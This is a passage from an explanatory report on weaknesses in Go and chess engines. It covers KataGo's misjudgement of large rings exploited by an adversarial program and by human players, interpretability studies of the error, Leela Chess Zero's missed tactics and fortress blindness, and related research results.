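Tony Wang, a Go novice on the team, beat the final adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to the project's page *Human games*. The team also let the public play the adversary for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, the adversary ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

In these games, the adversary's search still modelled its human opponents as KataGo. A better model might have improved its results, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other KataGo networks. Its attack on Latest worked well against cp127 but not against the much weaker cp39.

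### Other engines and human attackers

The researchers next played the same adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They did not retrain it, and it still used KataGo to model its opponent. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero's final network, which had up to 40,000 visits per move. Against ELF's final network with 80,000 visits, it won 5 of 142 (3.5%).

These rates are high compared with those of the best human players, who almost never beat either engine at such settings. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 in the world, yet the adversary loses to novices. The project's page *Transfer* shows two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With White's bonus set at 6.5 points, those are the largest margins possible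 on a full-sized board, so the adversary finished with every point.

When Wu set up ring positions by hand, Leela Zero and ELF misjudged them as badly as KataGo did, so the gap between the adversary's results against those two engines and its 97.3% against KataGo doesn't show that they evaluate rings better. He thinks the gap exists mainly because the adversary trained only against KataGo, and that the engines may also differ in how readily their ordinary moves let a ring form.

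Human players could apply the strategy more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo's b18c384nbt-uec network, which is probably at least as strong as Latest, when it used 100,000 visits per move. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. So KataGo's mistake was failing to protect the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

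On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot built on KataGo and the strongest available there at the time. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the bot three, five and finally nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a top professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many holes, and the bot could easily have saved its ring.

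The explainer describes his method in steps. The attacker makes a small group in the engine's territory that can barely live, lets the engine surround it, and loosely surrounds the engine's stones in turn. The attacker then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if the race is lost by a normal count, because the engine will often play elsewhere. The method still requires a good player. According to CHAI, other players have since used it to beat the engines Sai and Fine Art.

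### Wu's double-counting hypothesis

Wu thinks the engines count a ring's liberties or eyes more than once. A convolutional network passes information from point to point, so it could naturally count a long group's liberties by keeping running totals. If a stone receives a message that there are three liberties to its east, and it has another liberty directly above it, it can pass a total of four to its western neighbour. In a group with ends, each message eventually stops, and the totals can be right.

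The simplified diagram below shows the middle of a board, with X for Black and O for White. The outer white stones belong to safe groups that continue beyond the diagram, and White also occupies the point just beyond each of the four gaps.

```
12  O O O O . O O O O
11  O X X X X X X X O
10  O X O O O O O X O
 9  . X O . O . O X .
 8  O X O O O O O X O
 7  O X X X X X X X O
 6  O O O O . O O O O
    D E F G H J K L M
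```

The inner white group has two eyes, at G9 and J9, so Black cannot capture it. The black ring has no eyes and only four liberties, at H12, M9, H6 and D9. White can fill all four, and a club player would see that the ring is dead.

A message carrying a running total of liberties clockwise from H11 counts H12, M9, H6 and D9, and returns to H11 with a total of four. Unless the message also records where it started, it then counts H12 again, and the total reaches eight after two trips round the ring and twelve after three. At two points per block, a 40-block network has enough layers to carry a message round this ring about four times. KataGo's liberty inputs would not correct the total while the ring has four liberties, because they mark only groups with three or fewer.

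If the corner stone at E11 were white instead of black, the black chain would run the long way round from F11 to E10. It would still have the same four liberties and enclose the inner white group, but the running total would correctly end at four.

The correct method is to keep track of which points have already been counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, where a routine explores a network of points without recording which ones it has visited. Such a routine works on tree-shaped networks but fails on those with loops.

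Training gives an engine little reason to learn the better method. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common and cause no trouble, because a few network layers can recognise the whole shape.

When a large ring appears, it often survives. In an ordinary group, an eye may be "false" because the stones around it are not properly connected and the opponent can capture some of them. In a ring, those stones may be connected around the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon. An engine that overrates rings will therefore often predict the result correctly, even though its reason is wrong.

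The explainer's writer doubted that double counting fully explained the error, because KataGo solves many other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. He had edited many of the adversary's positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, as the white stone at E11 does in the diagram. KataGo's misjudgement then disappeared, whether most of the liberties were inside the ring or outside.

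Those edits are good evidence that the closed loop matters. They rule out the simpler idea that KataGo overrates any group that surrounds enemy stones, but they don't show that the network adds up liberties as it goes round the loop. Wu is more than 70% confident in the broad explanation, that the error comes from a convolutional network combined with too few examples. KataGo's judgements changed rapidly after he added ring positions to its training in December 2022, which also suggests that examples had been too scarce.

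Wu expects the miscount to show up more clearly with eyes than with liberties. Any group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so if the network counts one eye twice, it should rate the ring as completely safe. The effect of extra liberties is less predictable because it depends on the neighbouring groups. A group without eyes can have many liberties and still be dead if every group around it is permanently safe.

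Convolution is a less certain cause of the weakness than the shortage of examples. Wu said in early 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, would have less trouble with rings. The research team later trained one, which they estimate on their page *Vision transformer* to be just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. The original ring attack still works on it, so the weakness doesn't require passing messages between neighbours. This doesn't refute Wu's account of the other engines, because a transformer that rarely sees rings might learn its own faulty shortcut for them.

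### What changes inside KataGo when the ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one without. To make each pair, they changed the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or moved a single stone by one point. They chose changes that did not affect the best move, the state of any group or which player was ahead.

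One pair used an artificial position, another came from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, and a third was based on a game by the adversary. The ring was dead in the first two pairs and alive in the third. The researchers ran each board through the network without search and compared the numbers each layer produced.

In the position from Pelrine's game, the clearest difference appeared at layer 26 of Latest. Two or three of the layer's 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, while most of the others changed little. The same channels stood out in the artificial position. They also changed when the ring was alive, but less. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a near-ring that was already broken, and the channels no longer stood out.

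They also compared Latest with cp580, a later network whose training had included ring positions. Given the same board with a complete ring, the two networks differed in the channels that breaking the ring had changed. Training on rings had changed those channels in much the same way.

This shows that closing the ring has a strong and fairly localised effect on the network. It fits Wu's hypothesis but doesn't test its main claim, because the comparison doesn't show that the channels contain a count. They might just carry the network's overall judgement of who is winning. Latest evaluated the two boards very differently when the ring was dead. A channel carrying that judgement would therefore change sharply there, less when the ring was alive, and hardly at all in the check, which is the pattern the researchers saw.

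The error may start before layer 26. When Wang and colleagues compared nine KataGo networks from before and after the new training, the ones trained on rings began to differ clearly from Latest at around layers 21 and 22. The team says the channels at layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. The sample was also small, with three ring positions and one check, all tested on KataGo.

A more direct test would keep the ring closed and vary its true number of eyes or liberties. If the channels hold a running total, their values should rise with each added eye or liberty, and faster than in a matching broken ring. Researchers could also copy the channels' values from the broken-ring board into the network while it evaluates the closed ring, as Haoxing Du did for ladder breakers in Leela Zero. If this corrected the evaluation, the channels would be part of the cause of the error.

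## Missed tactics in Leela Chess Zero

A tactic is a short forced sequence, usually of checks, captures and direct threats, that wins material or gives checkmate. Early versions of Lc0 missed tactics that much weaker conventional engines found easily. Later networks are far better, but they still make some of the same errors when they play without search, and a few of these errors remain after a search of normal length.

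### Why a forced line can stay hidden

A conventional chess engine compensates for cruder judgement by searching a huge number of positions. DeepMind's 2017 AlphaZero paper reports that Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. Lc0 works like AlphaZero, so it depends heavily on its policy. This dependence causes the most trouble with sacrifices. Giving up a queen for a pawn is nearly always a blunder, so the policy usually gives such moves a low prior, including the rare one that forces mate.

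Lc0 reduces the problem by flattening the priors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) lists a default "policy temperature" of 1.359, so the engine raises each probability to the power 1/1.359 and rescales the results. In the earlier example of a refutation with a prior of 0.0003 against a favourite at 0.90, this cuts the ratio between them from 3,000 to 1 to about 360 to 1. The search will then try the refutation much sooner, but still late.

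### How averaging delays the switch

Finding the refutation doesn't settle the matter, because Lc0 rates a move by the average of all the evaluations below it. Suppose a move has 1,000 visits with a mean value of 0.80, where 1 is a certain win. The search then finds a reply that wins the engine's queen, and the position after it is worth 0. If every later visit through the move follows that reply, the mean after k more visits is

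mean = (1,000 × 0.80 + k × 0) / (1,000 + k) = 800 / (1,000 + k)

| Visits after the discovery (k) | Mean value of the move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 143 | 0.70 |
| 334 | 0.60 |
| 600 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

The search has to visit the losing move more than 600 more times before the move's mean value falls below 0.50. It needs more visits if it finds the refutation later. If it had found the refutation after 10,000 visits instead of 1,000, the move would need more than 6,000 further visits.

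The search can switch earlier if there is a good alternative. If another move holds steady at 0.70, the search turns to it after about 143 more visits to the refuted move, ignoring the exploration bonus. But Lc0 plays the move with the most visits, and the refuted move now has 1,143. An alternative with 100 visits at that point would need another 1,044 to overtake it. If Lc0 runs out of time before then, it plays the losing move even though its search has already found the refutation.

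Minimax search, which conventional engines use, has no such delay. It assumes that each side plays its best move, so it scores a move by the opponent's best reply. Once the search finds that one reply wins the queen, the move's score drops to 0, however many other replies looked harmless.

Averaging helps when the evaluations are noisy. If the network wrongly rates one position as lost, that error may make a minimax search reject a good move, but it barely changes an average over 1,000 visits. Lc0's method is therefore safer in quiet positions, though slower when a single reply decides the game.

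### The missing mates of 2018

In March 2018, Joseph Ellis complained in *Missing Mates*, a thread on the project's forum, that the engine often misjudged simple mates in two or three moves. He found this strange because the engine had played over 700,000 training games, and more than 85% of them had ended in checkmate.

When a line reaches checkmate, the program scores it by the rules of chess without running the network. Ellis suspected that this hid the network's inability to recognize checkmate, so he removed the rule and played 100 games with network 33 against the normal version. The normal version won 64.5 to 35.5, and Ellis announced that the network could not recognize checkmate. Two days later he withdrew the result because his change had stopped the program itself from detecting checkmate. A corrected version, in which the network had to evaluate the mated positions, won 37 games,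 lost 56 and drew 7. With network 45, it came out slightly ahead, which Ellis attributed to chance.

He also tracked 13 positions with a mate in one. When relying on their own evaluations of the final position, network 101 missed two of the mates, and networks 118 and 131 missed three. The three missed moves were Qh6, Qxg7 and Qxh2. In each, the queen lands next to the enemy king where a pawn or bishop protects it, one of the first mating patterns beginners learn. These misses reflect the network's knowledge more than the engine's play, since the normal program detects checkmate as soon as its search tries the move.

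The thread produced several explanations:

- A forum user called jkiliani thought that the young network simply gave mating moves too little probability, and that noise in the training games would eventually correct this.
- Gary Linscott, who had started the project, pointed out that the network never trained on checkmate positions themselves, because the program does not search after the game has ended. He expected training on the position just before mate to be enough.
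- Ellis wanted to add an input showing whether the king was in check. Linscott was willing to see it tested but doubted that the network would use it, since AlphaZero had learned king safety without one.
- A participant named Dan blamed averaging and predicted a gain of 700 Elo points from minimax, without offering a test on this engine.
- Kevin Clark suspected the convolutional design, which suits the local patterns of Go better than the long reach of rooks, bishops and queens.

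Andy Olsen suggested that the test might be at fault because Ellis had entered the positions without the preceding moves. Ellis repeated the test for network 45 with the full history, and the network detected the same mates. No one in the thread ran a comparable test of the other explanations. Misses declined as training continued, which fits jkiliani's view best, but the decline stalled at the end and 13 positions are too few to show a trend reliably.

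Some of the complaints were about how the networks finished won games, rather than about missed tactics. Balthazar Beutelwolf reported that network 103 had a won game but missed a mate in three at almost every move. Other users pointed out that training rewarded a win equally whether it took three moves or fifty. But Beutelwolf then described a game in which network 117 was three pieces ahead and allowed a draw by repetition, which lost it half a point. Current versions of Lc0 can predict how many moves remain and use this to slightly prefer shorter wins.

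Another user, Jeremy Zucker, found a game in which the engine missed four mates in one. Ellis replied that the misses were no cause for concern if it was a training game, because training games include deliberate randomness. A missed mate is therefore weak evidence of a tactical blind spot unless the engine's settings are known.

### 41 out of 100

In April 2018, Albert Silver tested Leela Chess Zero for the chess news site ChessBase. He gave it 100 basic tactical positions. Silver, a strong amateur, would have expected to solve them all himself. Leela solved 41, while Firefly, a conventional engine rated only 2250, solved 94.

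Silver expected Leela to lose badly to Firefly, but stopped the match of ten-minute games when Leela led 10–0. Leela then beat Delphil 3.2, rated 2494, by 15.5 to 4.5, and drew 14.5 to 14.5 with Nebula, rated above 2700. Silver wrote that in over 20 years of testing engines he had never seen positional play make up for such a large tactical weakness. Leela also found some difficult moves quickly. In one game it played the pawn move c5, which the conventional engine Komodo 11.2 needed over a minute to find on the same machine.

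The two results are compatible because a tactics test contains only positions where a forcing move wins. Such positions are less common in games, and the engine with the better position tends to have more of the winning tactics. Readers can therefore infer little from Silver's match results about how often Leela missed tactics, or from his test about how often those misses would lose a game. He did not report how much time each engine had per position.

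Linscott told Silver that the oversights were normal for a network still learning tactics. It had trained on 8.2 million games, compared with the 44 million he recalled for AlphaZero, and was much smaller, with 10 blocks and 128 channels to AlphaZero's 20 and 256. He also mentioned significant bugs in the training process. Because of these differences, Silver's test cannot show how much of the weakness came from the method itself.

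### Checking Lc0 against itself

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found tactical errors in Lc0 without needing to know the right move. They compared its evaluations of pairs of positions that should have the same value. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong.

They used four checks:

- Recommended move: evaluate a position, play the engine's own best move and evaluate again. The result should hardly change, because the first evaluation already assumes good play by both sides.
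- Forced move: do the same where only one move is legal.
- Mirroring: swap the two players' set-ups, so that White has Black's position and Black has White's.
- Board transformation: rotate or reflect a position that has no pawns and no castling, where direction makes no difference.

The first three checks each covered 400,000 positions from a database of games, and the last covered 200,000 artificial positions. Lc0 searched 400 nodes (roughly 400 visits) for each evaluation. The table gives the share of cases in which the evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

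| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The recommended-move check is the most relevant to tactics, because a large drop in evaluation after the engine's own move usually means that its search missed the opponent's reply. In a position from a master-level game, Lc0 as Black recommended the rook move Re8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Re8, a new search gave 0%, because the move let White force mate. The engine detected the danger when it searched from one turn later, which suggests that the first search had not explored White's reply enough.

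Differences above 0.5 occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. If an engine makes 40 moves a game and its games resemble those in the database, it would have one such difference in roughly every 80 games. Some of these differences will be harmless, since a large change can also mean that the engine's move was better than it first calculated.

The strong mirroring result is due in large part to the engine's design. Lc0 presents every position to the network from the side of the player to move, so the network hardly has to learn that White and Black are equivalent. This design doesn't help with rotated boards. In the artificial positions, each side had the same four pieces and no pawns. Such positions are rare in master games and probably in self-play too, so the network would have had few examples to learn from.

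Searching eight times as many nodes (3,200 instead of 400) reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept the ones with the largest inconsistencies. At 1,600 nodes, it found evaluation differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of board transformations, compared with 0.05% for random positions. As with KataGo, deliberately searching for errors found many more serious errors than ordinary sampling did. But these positions do not form a recognisable family, and nobody showed that an opponent could steer a game into them. Stockfish failed some of the same checks, so inconsistency is not limited to self-play engines. Its evaluation scale is too different from Leela's for a fair comparison of failure rates.

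### Future moves inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a Leela network works out some future moves even without search, rather than judging tactics only by surface patterns. They studied T82-768x15x24h, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Lc0 had begun switching from convolutional networks to transformers in 2022.

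The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much smaller Leela network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's choice of the knight move depended on information about the rook move two half-moves later.

They used activation patching, as Haoxing Du had for ladder breakers, but replaced the activations for one square at a time. For each puzzle, the replacements came from a board with a small change, such as an added pawn, that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the smaller network's output.

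Replacing the layer 10 numbers for the square where the third half-move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small extra output like the one Ju and colleagues used for ladders. It identified where the third half-move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained the same way on a network with random settings. The probe shows that the network contains this information, which it also uses, according to the patching results.

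*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect as far as the fifth half-move and, weakly, the seventh. It also found that the network considers alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. The effect varied greatly with the type of position. One of the main components that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as happens after many sacrifices.

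These findings are compatible with the missed tactics. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. Their results show that look-ahead contributes to many correct answers, but the study did not measure how often look-ahead fails or what happens when it does.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the failures using the same T82 network. They converted the activations after each layer into a policy, as if the network had ended there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, keeping only those where the network gave more than 50% probability to every later move of the solution once the earlier ones had been played.

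Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network rated a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture) above the correct one. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those take two moves. In one mate in two, the correct first move had a prior of 5.8%. The median prior for the correct move across the whole collection was 15.9%, so the policy typically underrates the move but doesn't come close to excluding it.

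Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third half-move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved ones, and disrupting that information made the right move less likely. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. Shifting the numbers in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

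This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves suppresses many correct sacrifices, although it does not show how the network implements that preference. The preference is also useful. In a tournament without search, the full network's policy was about 600 Elo points stronger than the policy from the second-to-last layer. Removing the last layer would recover some sacrifices but make the engine much weaker in ordinary play.

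Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the original training settings to find out whether training had taught the network the wrong answers. These settings count an untried move at the root as a certain win until the search has visited it, so every legal move gets at least one visit. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits, and an average of 93.1% of them went to the right move. If the positions had occurred in training, the policy would have learned to prefer the solution. They most likely never occurred, which fits the coverage explanation. The experiment doesn't show how many such examples the network would need before it recognised new sacrifices.

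### Tactical results with and without search

Without search, T82 solved 88.6% of a separate set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the policy found every move or reached mate. Silver's test used different positions, so the rise from 41% does not measure progress. But T82 used only one evaluation per move, while the 2018 engine used search. T82 is no longer the strongest Leela network, and Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too.

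Search finds most of the tactics that the policy misses. The next table shows how often Lc0, at its default settings, played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Search limit (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The engine solves 0% of the puzzles at one node because it then plays the policy's top move, and the researchers chose puzzles where that move is wrong. It recovers quickly with more search because the value estimate is usually right in these positions. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top move. A few visits to the sacrifice are therefore enough for the search to explore it further.

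These figures probably overstate the engine's tactical strength somewhat. The collection contains only puzzles whose solution appeared in some layer of the network and whose later moves the policy found easily. Each puzzle also begins when the winning move is already available. During a game, Lc0 has to detect an opponent's tactic several half-moves ahead, where each line gets only a small share of the visits. This leads to mistakes like Re8.

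Most forgotten puzzles are blind spots of the policy but not of the full engine by the tests used for Go, because a search of about a second finds the answer. The 71 puzzles that Lc0 failed to solve at any limit up to 2,048 nodes are stronger candidates for blind spots of the full engine. The training search missed 49 puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in every one. In most of those, the network rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits.

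## Fortresses and endgames in Leela Chess Zero

In a fortress, the side with less material draws because the opponent cannot break in, however long the game lasts. This differs from the tactics that Lc0 misses, which are short lines that change the result. People can often recognize a fortress at a glance, while an engine may keep reporting the same large advantage for the side with more material as it searches deeper.

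### A position that Black cannot change

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed the position below as a puzzle about what is special about human thinking. White is to move. Uppercase letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
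   a b c d e f g h
```

White has a king and four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. All three bishops move only on dark squares, so they cannot take White's pawns, which are all on light squares, or check White's king while it stays on light squares. None of Black's other pieces can move. The queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pieces, every black pawn is blocked, and White's pawn on c6 guards the black king's only free square. White draws by moving only the king and keeping it on light squares.

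A search has trouble detecting this. The game ends in a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. While the evaluation favours Black, the search avoids repetition for Black, and three bishops have plenty of new squares to move to. To reach the fifty-move limit, the search would have to follow one line for 100 half-moves. In May 2020, Louis Zulli posted a search of a middlegame position, run with one of Lc0's T60 networks, in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (yurikvelo, 2018). After 408,349 nodes, the search's deepest line was 36 half-moves long.

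In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave Penrose's position to a version of AlphaZero they had retrained at DeepMind. Its policy gave every legal move about the same probability, although only king moves to light squares draw. The position is a draw, but the network's raw value predicted a win for White, and a search of a million simulations changed this to a loss. The first prediction is so strange, given how little material White has, that the position was probably far outside the network's training data.

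### What self-play can learn about fortresses

Self-play can label a fortress correctly even when both copies misjudge it, an advantage it lacks with the large Go groups that neither copy tries to capture. The attacker makes no progress, the game ends in a draw, and the training program labels its positions as draws. If the structure is common enough, the network will learn to evaluate it correctly. The label can still be wrong when the defender makes a random training move that lets the attacker break through.

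The network gets much less data on rare structures, and less still on the decision to build one. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives an example in which White is far behind and has to sacrifice a bishop with Ba4+. After Black's king takes it, White advances five pawns in turn, the first four with check and the fifth locking the board. ChessBase writes that a computer will play the wrong move here and lose. In self-play, White has to find all six moves before the game can be labelled a draw. If the policy gives the sacrifice a tiny probability, White keeps losing from this position and the value head is trained to predict a loss.

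The attacker can also make a mistake before the fortress is complete. The grandmaster Luke McShane recalls a famous case from 1970 in his Spectator column (*Man and machine*, 2025). Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight, and Arshak Petrosian, playing White, took it at once. The pawns then locked, and White's extra queen could not break through. Analysis shows that White could have won by delaying the capture.

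Zahavy and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They assembled a Penrose set of 53 positions, which included Penrose's two puzzles, other fortresses and blocked positions, and variations on these. The engine had to estimate the result of each position. A second collection, the Challenge set, contained puzzles that take several correct moves to solve, including the bishop sacrifice above. They then trained AlphaZero by starting half of its self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions. Wu also used chosen starting positions for KataGo. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

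| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Half of games start from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Also from later positions in the solutions | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| More random choice of early moves | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Varied counts towards the fifty-move limit | 94.1% | 100% |

The last change was to the starting value of one network input, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. The researchers normally set this count to 0 when a game started from a puzzle, but now they also used 20, 40, 60 and 80. From a count of 80, the draw is only 20 half-moves away, so the network could learn more easily that these positions end in draws.

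The improvement on the Penrose set is probably smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, AlphaZero with the same training settings and search budget scores 40.9% on this set instead of 3.6%. The researchers counted estimates as correct if they were within either 0.25 or 0.1 of the true result, and a different threshold may explain some of the difference between the two scores. According to their solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so an engine that called every position a draw would score 87%.

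When the researchers trained the engine on a random 36 of the 53 positions, it judged 15 of the other 17 correctly, about as many as it would have by calling every position a draw. They then trained it on all the positions except Penrose's best-known one and its variations. It judged only 2 of these 17 omitted positions correctly, although 15 of them are draws. Training on other locked positions had helped it very little with these.

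### Is Leela blind to fortresses?

People often say that Leela does not understand fortresses. For example, the LessWrong essay *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says that Leela does no better than other engines on positions where extra material is not enough to win.

The best evidence for this comes from a 2021 study of several Lc0 networks by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, which Zahavy and colleagues summarise. He collected fortresses and altered them by adding or removing pieces. With a million simulations, the strongest network solved some of them but not all. Many failures came from the search, which had not explored the right move enough. Results improved when he considered several of the engine's top moves or guided it through the stages of a position. In other cases the engine found the right move, but its value for the position was still wrong.

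In the forum post *Leela saw this endgame fortress in 16 ply ahead*, Nay Lin Tun describes a game from a TCEC final in which Stockfish, as White, reached an ending with two bishops against a rook. Stockfish rated its advantage at 1.47, while Leela rated it at 0.65, down from 1.00 a little earlier. Both engines expected the same moves, and the game was drawn. Nay Lin Tun concludes that Leela had recognised a fortress. That is possible, but 0.65 is still an advantage for White, and the two engines' scales are not directly comparable.

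A more convincing example is a game from April 2025, in which Stockfish played White against Leela in the Classical Cup 4, an engine competition. White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win a pawn. Stockfish evaluated the position as essentially won. On move 47, Leela captured on f5 with its queen and let a white pawn take it. Leela then placed its remaining pieces so that White's queen and two rooks could not break through. On move 83, Stockfish sacrificed a rook to open the position, which McShane calls the only try. But Black's pieces covered every square where the queen could enter, and the engines drew after 132 moves.

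Leela had to steer toward this fortress before it was on the board, which should be the harder part to learn from self-play. But Leela could give up the queen without evaluating the result as a certain draw. The sacrifice only had to rate higher than its other moves, which may all have been losing. McShane does not say which network Leela used or how long it searched. He notes that Stockfish won the match.

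Stockfish's evaluation also seems to depend on how much extra material the attacker has. Zahavy and colleagues tested variations of Penrose's position on a web version of Stockfish that was not at full strength. It correctly rated the position with one black bishop as a draw, but rated those with two or three as winning for Black, although the extra bishops can do no more than the first. It also made the opposite mistake in a related position, rating it a draw when White could win by collecting pawns on the far side of the board.

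The general claim about Leela is therefore too strong. Stockfish also fails on fortresses where the attacker has a large material lead and many harmless moves to search, and it did so in a competitive game in April 2025. Leela's documented failures come mainly from collected puzzles and altered positions, whose structure may be unlike anything in its training games. No one has compared the two engines on a large sample of fortresses from ordinary play.

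### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to improve AlphaZero without showing it the puzzles. They trained a team of up to ten players that share one network. An extra input tells the network which player it is representing. One of them, player 0, trains only to win. The others also earn a bonus for playing differently from the rest of the team:

bonus = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ_i − ψ_j)

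Here φ records where the pieces are after a move, and ψ_i is the average of φ over player i's games. ψ_j is the same average for the teammate most similar to player i, and d is the distance between the two averages. While d is below the target ℓ, player i earns a bonus for putting pieces where that teammate seldom does. The bonus is zero at d = ℓ and its sign reverses beyond that, which stops the players from becoming so different that they play badly.

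Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a rule chooses whose answer to use. The main rule picks the player with the lowest evaluation among those close to the highest, to guard against overestimates. The researchers also counted how often at least one player was right. This is an upper limit on what a selection rule could achieve, since no real rule can know the answer in advance.

The next table gives the percentage of the Penrose set that each engine judged correctly. The shorter search was two minutes for the conventional engines and a million simulations for AlphaZero and the team. The longer search was 20 minutes or 100 million simulations. For the longer search's results, AlphaZero and the team had also trained longer, and the team had ten players instead of five. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses.

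| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Team, player 0 alone | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Team, player chosen by the rule | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| Team, at least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% |

One position is worth about 1.9 percentage points, so with the longer search the team gained only two or three positions over AlphaZero. Player 0 alone achieved this gain, which suggests that the gain came from training alongside varied opponents and not from choosing between players. Extra time helped Stockfish 15 more. All the engines did worse than they would have by calling every position a draw.

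Diversity helped more on puzzles that require finding a move. With the longer search, the team raised the share of puzzles solved from 30.0% to 42.2% on the Challenge set and from 66.0% to 77.6% on a set of 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts. Different players explore different moves, so diversity should help most when a good move has a low prior, and less when every player's network misjudges the position.

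The team also scored about 50 Elo points above AlphaZero at 400 simulations a move when the player was chosen using results from other games with the same opening. On the fortresses, however, diversity helped far less than starting training games from those positions.

### Endings with exact answers

Users have complained about Leela's endgames more generally. In yurikvelo's thread, one participant doubted that a network could learn to win every kind of difficult ending. Researchers at the University of Alberta tested this with tablebases.

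Haque and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier Lc0 examples, tested version 0.27 on nine types of three- and four-piece endings, using every position in which the choice of move could change the result. They compared two networks from the T60 run. The weak one, 600060, had only 60 training updates from a random start. The strong one, 608927, was the run's best as of May 2021. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table covers the four-piece endings, and its last column gives the number of mistakes because the percentages are so small.

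| Ending | Positions | Weak, policy only | Weak, 400 visits | Strong, policy only | Strong, 400 visits (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 8.5% | 0.62% | 0.15% | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 8.9% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 46 |
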